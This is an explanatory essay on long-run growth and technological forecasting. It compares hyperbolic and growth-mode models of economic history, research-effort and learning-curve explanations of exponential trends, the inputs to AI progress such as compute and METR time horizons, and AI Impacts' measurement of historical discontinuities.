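The table of contributions shows that computing added more to growth than electricity did. This is compatible with Gordon's case, which is about a whole cluster of inventions that included electricity. Of the 2.15% annual growth in 1899–1929, 1.35 percentage points came from productivity gains that Crafts does not attribute to electricity. Gordon's case would be much weaker if it compared only electricity with computing.

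### Steady acceleration or separate growth modes?

These changes all took place within a few centuries of unusually fast growth. Growth rates have risen enormously over many thousands of years, and economists disagree about whether they rose continuously or in a few steps. The answer affects what counts as the trend, and therefore what counts as a break from it.

In 1993, Michael Kremer proposed that growth accelerates continuously. More people have more ideas, and better ideas support more people, so the growth rate rises with the size of the population. The growth rate is s·y^B, where y is the size of the population or economy and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is 0, and y reaches infinity at a finite date if B is above 0. In Kremer's version, B is 1, which gives a hyperbolic curve like the one von Foerster fitted to world population.

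In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) applied the idea to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, adding random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. He illustrates the feedback with a simple economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles all four inputs, output rises to 4, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. The next round of reinvestment is four times as large and triples every input, which multiplies output by 9. The growth rate rises because part of the output goes into technology.

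In Roodman's fitted model, world output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. A smooth curve through the data puts output at $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which means it would double about every year and a half. The actual doubling between 2000 and 2019 took 19 years. Roodman does not expect infinite output and takes the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could explode or collapse.

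Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fits the same kind of history with a few exponential growth modes in succession. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, gives these doubling times in his preferred model:

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
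| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The model combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two add up, as in the new-industry example above. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. So even in a model built from separate modes, the Industrial Revolution was a slow transition that reached its midpoint only around 2020.

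Hanson's forecast comes from the ratios between the doubling times. Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If the next mode were faster than industry by one of these factors, world output would double every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson thinks such a transition is likely within a century if the pattern holds. But two ratios are very little evidence for a pattern, and the model's record is mixed. With data only up to 1900, it predicted that world output would grow 22-fold in the 20th century, but output grew 37-fold. With data up to 2000, it implies growth of 5% to 5.5% a year over the next two decades and a doubling in about 13 years, compared with Roodman's 19.

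### Can the early data decide?

Hanson's model fits much better than a hyperbolic curve, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10%, but the comparison depends on the quality of the data. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traced the sources and found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also examined newer archaeological data and found almost no support for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off transition explains that at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does.

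A single error in the historical population estimates could erase the evidence that growth accelerated. Much of this work relies on figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the doubling time falls from about 1,850 years before 1 CE to about 1,130 years after it. If the true population in 1 CE was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling time instead rises from about 1,670 years to about 2,030, which means growth slowed.

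In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE may be too poor to use, but still preferred continuous acceleration. He argued that a series of three exponentials has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Yet it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best and growth kept accelerating for centuries. The poor fit is a fair objection to three exponentials, but less so to Garfinkel's looser idea of a single transition lasting several centuries.

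The three readings imply different things about the future. If growth is hyperbolic, the slower growth of recent decades is a departure from a long trend of acceleration, and a new surge would be a return to that trend. If growth comes in modes, a surge would be a true slope change, and it could be extremely fast. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in one year and by 6% in the next. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, there is no particular historical reason to expect another such change, and the case for one has to rest on the technology itself.

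*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, argues that it matters little whether growth accelerated continuously or moved through separate modes, because both patterns make explosive growth this century plausible. It also concedes that a series of modes need not follow a regular pattern. Only Garfinkel's reading would change the conclusion, and the early data are too weak to rule it out.

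### How large past breaks were, and how long they took to show

Past technological breaks were small in percentage points. Annual productivity growth in England rose by about 0.2 points around 1600 and 0.3 points around 1810. British labour productivity growth rose by just under half a point after 1780, and American total factor productivity growth by about 0.9 points after 1890. These changes mattered because they lasted. An extra half-point a year puts output per hour only 5% above its old path after ten years, but 16% above after thirty.

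Errors in the data can easily be larger than the break. The estimates built on Deane and Cole overstated labour productivity growth in 1801–1830 by one percentage point a year, twice the size of the break. Errors can also create breaks. Economists long believed that British productivity had stalled between 1899 and 1913, and some blamed a gap between the age of steam and the age of electricity. In the old figures, total factor productivity growth fell from 0.7% a year to zero, but in the newer ones that Crafts uses, it fell from 0.81% to 0.42%, after a larger slowdown in the 1870s.

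A large change in slope does not have to come from a new technology either. British output per hour grew by 0.70% a year in 1924–1937 and by 3.74% in 1950–1973, when Western Europe was catching up with the United States. Growth slowed from 2.08% a year in 1995–2007 to 0.07% in 2007–2016, after the financial crisis. Both changes were several times larger than any during the Industrial Revolution.

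A test by Roodman suggests how long it takes to recognise a break, even with good data. He fitted his model to world output up to 1700 and used it to forecast 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, so an outcome that high had about a one-in-twenty chance under the old pattern. This would have hinted at a break without proving it, half a century after Watt's engine. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, although each forecast was based on data that included the fast growth before it. Only the three results together make a strong case that the 19th century departed from the earlier pattern. The four most recent forecasts, for dates since 1990, were too high.

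Signs of the change may have been visible much earlier in narrower series. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson suggests that the growth in journals was the new growth mode while it was still too small to affect total output. But many things grow quickly while they are small, and Hanson notes that almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy begins to limit them. A fast-growing sector is therefore an early sign of a break only in the rare case where it keeps its pace as it becomes large.

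## What drives an exponential curve, and what does the curve leave out?

An exponential curve does not show what keeps the growth going. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that such a law makes progress depend on the date and leaves out research and other things that people can control. A forecaster with only the curve can extend it but cannot tell when the growth will end.

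Steady exponential growth could come from research effort that keeps rising, from new technologies that take over as old ones reach their limits, or from the experience manufacturers gain as they produce more. Knowing the cause would help, because different causes run out in different ways.

### Rising research effort

Economists often describe technical progress with a research equation:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

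Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how strongly growth responds to extra research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If it is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to improve the technology as it advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If β is above 0, each further 1% improvement takes more work than the last.

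To find the conditions for steady growth, take logarithms of both sides:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ + λ·ln S − β·ln A

When growth is steady, the left side does not change over time, so the changes on the right must cancel out. If effort grows at the rate g_S and the technology at the rate g_A, then λ·g_S = β·g_A, which gives

g_A = λ·g_S / β

For example, if λ is 1, β is 0.5 and effort grows by 5% a year, the technology grows by 10% a year. This result depends on the growth rate of effort, not its amount. Doubling the research staff once would raise the technology's growth to 20% at first, but growth would then drift back to 10%. The result would be a level jump spread over some years, leaving the technology at four times its level on the old path. A slope change would require effort to grow faster permanently, or β or λ to change.

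Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research effort and progress in several fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For computer chips, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity, the percentage improvement per unit of effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold when the industry's spending is counted in other ways.

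If λ is 1, these figures imply a β of about 7/35, or 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%, so β was above 3. Diminishing returns were therefore much milder in chips than in the whole economy, but research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly. Across the whole economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Bloom and colleagues also found exceptions, such as cancer research, where productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell.

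Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people. Research became far more productive when measured in transistors instead of percentages. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, each researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point by suggesting that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Either way, the straight line of Moore's law depended on an 18-fold increase in research effort, which the line does not show.

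The research equation also predicts that if effort stops growing, the technology will keep improving, but its growth rate will fall. After t years, that rate will be g_A / (1 + λ·g_S·t), where g_S is the rate at which effort used to grow. In chips, where effort had grown by about 7% a year, growth would take 14 years to fall from 35% to 17.5%. The slowdown would be so gradual that an observer might not recognise it for several years.

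### A chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) offers another explanation, which does not require any single technology to keep improving. He argues that each method of computing follows an S-curve, and that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit. Together, the S-curves look like one continuous exponential. His evidence is the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. They span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes.

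On a logarithmic scale, the 49 machines form a line that bends upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time Kurzweil was writing. He is therefore claiming superexponential growth, a stronger claim than Schwab's.

In Kurzweil's model, better computers help people design the next generation, and spending on computing also grows exponentially. Knowledge of how to build computers grows at a percentage rate proportional to spending. This is equivalent to the research equation with λ at 1 and β at 0, so the model assumes that improvements never get harder to find. But in Bloom and colleagues' chip data, effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, which contradicts this assumption. A switch to a new technology might make improvements easy to find again, but their data cover only one technology,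 so they can't be used to check this.

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to 20th-century data implies that by 2025 computing speed per dollar would be multiplying by about 2.2 each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field, shows the performance per dollar of AI chips multiplying by only 1.49 a year since 2023. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, compared with every year in Kurzweil's 2001 report. Three years is a short period, and chip prices also reflect demand, but these figures show no sign of the continued acceleration he expected.

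In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another but argues that the series must end, because the small curves fit inside a larger S-curve that also levels off. The small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter towards both ends. Kurzweil sees ever-shorter generations of technology as a sign of acceleration, but Modis thinks they show that the larger process is running out. By Modis's calculation, a warehouse worker who notices product names changing three times as often as before could infer that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted.

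Modis also calculates how late a ceiling becomes detectable. An exponential that matches the early part of a logistic curve later exceeds it by a fraction p / (1 − p), where p is the share of the ceiling reached so far. At 13% of the ceiling, the gap is 15%, which Modis considers enough to distinguish the two curves clearly. The ceiling is then only about seven times the current level.

This calculation helps only if the ceiling can be estimated, and Modis's own results suggest that this is hard. An S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion, while one fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1,750 billion, around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. Modis suggests that the smaller curve may be one step within the larger. But if curves fitted to the same population can give ceilings more than a hundred times apart, fitting a curve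 cannot establish when growth will end.

Modis's forecasts have also been wrong. He put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of Americans and not much above 67% of people in the European Union, but use now exceeds 90% in both places. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he later argued that an exponential trend would have produced major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. This test depends heavily on what counts as a milestone, since modern AI methods spread widely in the same period. Even his S-curve allows for a surge, since he expects the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology.

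### Learning by producing

In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making aeroplanes falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Manufacturers learn by making things, so the number they have made matters more than the date. Wright's law and the general form of Moore's law are

Wright: cost = b·x^(−w)

Moore: cost = a·e^(−mt)

where x is the total number of units produced so far, w is the strength of learning, m is the rate at which cost falls each year, and a and b are constants.

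Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = c·e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives cost = b·c^(−w)·e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = w·g, so the two laws fit the past equally well. If production grows by 20% a year and w is 0.5, for instance, cost falls by about 10% a year. Under Wright's law, this fall comes from a 29% saving with each doubling of cumulative production, whereas under Moore's law it comes simply from the passing of time.

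The two laws give different cost forecasts when production growth changes. If growth slows to 10% a year, costs still fall by 10% a year under Moore's law, to 37% of today's level after ten years, but by only 5% a year under Wright's law, to 61%. A government deciding whether to subsidise production would want to know which law is right, because extra production would bring costs down sooner only under Wright's law.

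Nagy and colleagues compared these laws and several others on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. They fitted each law to the early part of a series, forecast the later costs, and measured the error. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between the laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which explains why the two laws performed similarly.

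Their data therefore contain few cases that could separate the two explanations. They also tried a formula that combined learning with the passing of time. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign that the two effects could not be separated with these data. Even a clear link between production and cost would not show which caused the other, since lower prices also lead people to buy more. Information technologies improved faster than most others in the study, but beer also followed an exponential curve, as steam engines and clocks had in earlier centuries.

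### The inputs to AI progress

AI progress presents the same difficulty, because its inputs have grown together. The main inputs are training compute (the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model), better algorithms, better data, and the compute a model uses for each answer. The table gives recent growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard, its February 2026 article *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Anson Ho (for software), and its *Data Insights* (for the capacity to run AI agents).

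| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | recent trend |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Software efficiency, from algorithms and data | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | best guess, early 2026 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | latest year |

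Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Spending grew 3.5× a year and chips improved 1.49× a year, which multiply to about 5.2×, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. Better chips alone would have raised training compute by about half each year.

Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of new chips grows 2.5× a year, so if the compute used for the largest training run grows 5× a year, its share of the supply doubles each year. If that run used 1% of the supply today, it would need all of it in less than seven years. Companies also need chips to serve their customers, so the limit would come sooner.

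Software efficiency means reaching the same ability with less training compute. Multiplying it by the actual compute gives effective compute, the amount a developer with older software would have needed. Ho's best guess of 10× a year is very uncertain, and published estimates for the initial stage of training range from about 1.1× to 300×. Researchers often do not know how much compute a company used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can reveal a long trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three figures that agree much more closely, with the compute requirement halving every six to eight months, but one is an informal guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

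Much of this software progress may be better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge suggests that an older model, Llama 2, probably retains more information than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts and the history of internet spam. Developers have learned to leave such material out and train on text closer to the tasks they care about. They also use one model's output to train another. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train it. That 3% excludes the compute needed to train the larger model in the first place, so a developer cannot advance the frontier just by repeating this method.

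Other software progress may depend on compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure what each contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10. That leaves at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

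Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that some innovations help more at larger scale. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 calculations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending such trends to the size of modern training runs accounts for most of the missing gain, although this extrapolates across about five powers of ten. If they are right, part of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from using a few old ideas at larger scale, and that part would slow down if compute stopped growing.

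The last input is compute per answer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as large as the transformer on some benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Capabilities kept rising while total training compute, the old driver, temporarily stopped growing, so a chart of capabilities would not have shown the switch.

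Longer answers cost more, so this input has an economic limit. A comment under Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes comparing how fast the cost of running the model doubles with how fast the length of the tasks it can do doubles. If cost grows faster, the model will eventually be more expensive than the person it replaces. The article itself concludes that this kind of spending probably does not explain most recent progress.

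### Why have time horizons risen so steadily?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Among leading models, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The trend is unusually regular for a measure of AI ability, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

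One explanation, which the philosopher Toby Ord has applied to METR's data, is that a long task is a series of steps, each with the same chance of failure. A model that fails 1% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row. If it fails 0.5% of steps, that number rises to about 138. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the horizon, and a steady exponential rise in horizons means the failure rate falls by a constant percentage per period.

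This usefully restates the problem but does not explain why failures fall so regularly. Perhaps developers keep multiplying the amount of relevant training data, and each multiplication removes a similar share of the remaining failures. Or perhaps they fix the most common failures before each release and leave the rarer ones for later. If each release removes the same fraction, horizons grow exponentially. The trend would slow in the first case when useful data became scarce, and speed up in the second if developers found a faster way to fix failures.

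Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, attribute the trend to compute. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and they apply the research equation to algorithms, with compute for experiments as the research effort. In steady growth, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

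growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the model implies that γ is constant too. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon, and its doubling time would go from 7 months to 14.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in a fairly straight line, and a common slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Two families are limited evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other mathematical models would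 fit these results as well.

Their forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than on the old trend, because more of the progress towards it would happen after compute growth slows. The forecast assumes that compute is the only bottleneck in research, so it excludes a future in which AI systems do the research themselves.

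### One curve, several futures

The growth rates above show how much the cause matters. Suppose the seven-month doubling time came from yearly increases of 5× in compute and 10× in software efficiency, which together multiply effective compute by 50. Suppose also that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute. The table shows what would happen if one input then reached its limit.

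| What changes | Growth in compute | Growth in software efficiency | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5× | 10× | 7 months |
| Training budgets stop growing; software progress does not depend on compute | 1.49× | 10× | 10 months |
| Software progress stops, for example because good data runs out | 5× | 1× | 17 months |
| Training budgets stop growing; software progress depends entirely on compute | 1.49× | 1.8× | 28 months |

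All four rows start from the same history, but when budgets stop growing, the doubling time is either 10 months or 28, depending on whether software progress needs more compute. METR's curve cannot show whether it does, because compute and software improved together throughout the period it covers. Experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues can settle the question, as could a period in which one input slowed while the other kept improving.

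The change would also come quickly. Under the research equation, the growth rate of chip progress would take about 14 years to halve after research effort stopped growing. For algorithmic progress, it would take about seven months, if effort means compute that has been growing by 5× a year and λ is 1. Faster growth in inputs makes progress faster, but also makes it slow sooner once that growth stops. The best advance warning will probably come from budgets and construction sites, since Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

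## How is a technological discontinuity measured?

A discontinuity is an abrupt gain far above what the past trend predicts. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, searched the history of technology for such gains to learn how likely one is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, with additions until 2020) measures each gain by the number of years the past trend would have needed to produce it.

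### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. Collect technologies that people think improved suddenly.
2. Choose something to measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and find its record values over time.
3. For each new record, decide whether earlier progress was linear or exponential, and work out its average rate.
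4. Divide the gain since the last record by that rate, then subtract the years that actually passed.
5. Call the result moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

In AI Impacts' own example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, a gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. The general formulas are

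Linear trend: size = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

Exponential trend: size = ln(y₁ / y₀) / g − (t₁ − t₀)

where y₀ and t₀ are the value and date of the last record, y₁ and t₁ those of the new one, r is the amount gained per year and g the exponential growth rate. If the researchers treated the same series as exponential, with growth of a third of a percent a year (2 units on 600), the jump would be about 81 years.

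Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its expected progress all at once has a discontinuity of zero. A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier records formed a clear enough trend and the new one falls well outside it.

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look larger in slow fields. A one-off gain of 50% equals 4.3 years of progress at 10% a year, 41 years at 1% and 406 years at 0.1%. In AI, progress is so fast that the thresholds are almost impossible to reach. METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, so a ten-year jump would be 17 doublings at once, a factor of about 145,000. It would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that need some 70 years of full-time work. Even a two-year jump, far too small for AI Impacts to count, would multiply the horizon by 11.

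### Ten jumps of more than a century

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They found at least one jump of over ten years in 20 of the trends, and at least one of over a century in 15. There were 88 jumps in all, but the researchers judged only 20 of them robust, usually because the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to say what the trend had been. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century:

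| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
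| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
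| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Some famous inventions show no clear discontinuity. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using the drug widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 perhaps put the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are too poor to be sure.

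### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*. On these round numbers, power had been doubling every 500 years, and the bomb added 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. Using more exact dates and values, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. The old trend was so flat that the jump is still more than 3,000 years with a linear trend, or with an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder.

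There is no sign of such a jump in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. This comparison favours TNT, because it sets the price of the raw explosive against that of a finished nuclear bomb.

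AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a general reason for the difference. People search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones, which keeps progress smooth. Armies cared about power per unit of weight, but probably cared more about cost. The explanation is plausible, but the bomb is only one case, and its price data are weak.

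Sudden spending also played a part. Over a few years, the United States spent the equivalent of roughly 1% of its 1943 GDP on the bomb, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* considers how this spending relates to the jump. The size of the jump came from physics, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and no budget could have made TNT thousands of times more powerful. Money mainly affected the date, and a smaller project would probably have produced the same jump some years later. The government may also have spent so much because it expected a jump, since physicists could see by about 1939 how much there was to gain.

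### The transatlantic telegraph

Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first telegraph cable under the Atlantic worked for about six weeks in 1858, and a permanent one followed in 1866. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the two cables as jumps of 2,085 and 1,335 years of progress at the previous rate. Two such jumps can occur within eight years partly because the researchers switch to a faster trend only after two surprisingly fast records in a row.

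These figures apply to a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. The 1858 cable took more than 16 hours to transmit 98 words from Queen Victoria. At that speed, a ship would have delivered a message of over 1,400 words sooner, so the cable brought no progress for long letters. The researchers also measured the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers. By that measure, telecommunications had no jump of over ten years between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both cables.

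Telegraphs worked on land before 1858, but they could not affect the Atlantic record until a cable spanned the ocean. The record then reflected all their earlier progress at once. Aeroplanes followed the same pattern. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Speed and range had improved steadily, but the record jumped by 351 years because it required both.

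Such a jump can be predictable. Anyone who tracked the speed and range of planes separately before 1919 could have seen that planes would overtake ships by a wide margin as soon as they could make the crossing.

### Chess programs and AlexNet

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs from thousands of games on standard hardware. It uses the Elo scale, on which a given gap in points always means the same expected result. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best program's rating rose in a fairly straight line from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Ordinary chess programs were still improving at their usual rate when IBM's special-purpose machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

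The most noticeable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. The association moved some programs to faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists, which kept their old hardware, also jumped around that time, so both hardware and software contributed.

AlexNet is a harder case because the size of its jump depends on how progress is measured. This neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, and many researchers date the current era of AI from it. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, compared with 25.8% for the 2011 winner and 28.2% for the 2010 winner. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement would have taken almost four years. It took one, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends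 in image recognition* also gives a jump of four years using the logarithm of the error rate, and six using 1 divided by the error rate.

None of these figures is very reliable, because the earlier trend is based on a single year-to-year change. The three-year jump would shrink to 1.5 years if the 2011 winner had done one percentage point better, and grow to 6.4 years if it had done one point worse. AlexNet is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

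### Why the frequency is an upper bound

The AI Impacts researchers looked specifically for jumps and gathered about 90 suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. They then studied the cases for which they could find data. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a robust jump of more than a century of progress. Because the search favoured trends with jumps, the researchers treat this share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, since they covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

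The frequency of jumps also depends on whether they are counted per trend, per new record or per year. A robust jump of more than a century occurred in 32% of trends but in only 1.4% of new records, and about once per thousand years in an average trend. These jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. A forecaster estimating the chance of a jump next year should start from the one-in-a-thousand figure, although many of the years counted come from centuries of slow progress.

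Jumps were much more common in measures of product features, such as the size of a ship, which are useful but not the product's main purpose. The 16 measures that the researchers classed this way had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A jump in a single feature is therefore weak evidence of a break in the whole technology.

### How the choice of curve changes the result

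The Royal Navy's largest warships grew more than threefold between 1701 and 1860, from 1,883 to 6,039 tons by an old measure of cargo capacity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* treats this growth as linear up to 1804 and exponential after that, and finds eleven jumps, each equal to between 10 and 77 years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump came in 1860 with HMS Warrior, one of the first two armour-plated warships with iron hulls.

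The researchers also tried a hyperbolic curve, in which c and d are constants:

tonnage = (1 / (c·year + d))^(1/3)

This hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869. No ship is more than ten years ahead of it, and Warrior's jump falls from 77 years to nine. This result is almost guaranteed for the later ships, because the curve predicts ships of any size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1860 cannot be more than nine years early. The older ships are a fairer test. HMS Hibernia, launched in 1804, was 25 years ahead of the ordinary trend. It could have been up to 65 years ahead of the hyperbola, but it was no more than ten years ahead.

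The hyperbola therefore describes the growth of these ships well until about 1860. A naval planner in 1840 who expected exponential growth would have been surprised repeatedly, and might have called each new ship a breakthrough. One who expected hyperbolic growth would have made better predictions for two decades and then failed completely. Superexponential growth looks like a series of jumps to anyone who assumes an exponential, so repeated surprises are a reason to try another curve before declaring several breaks.

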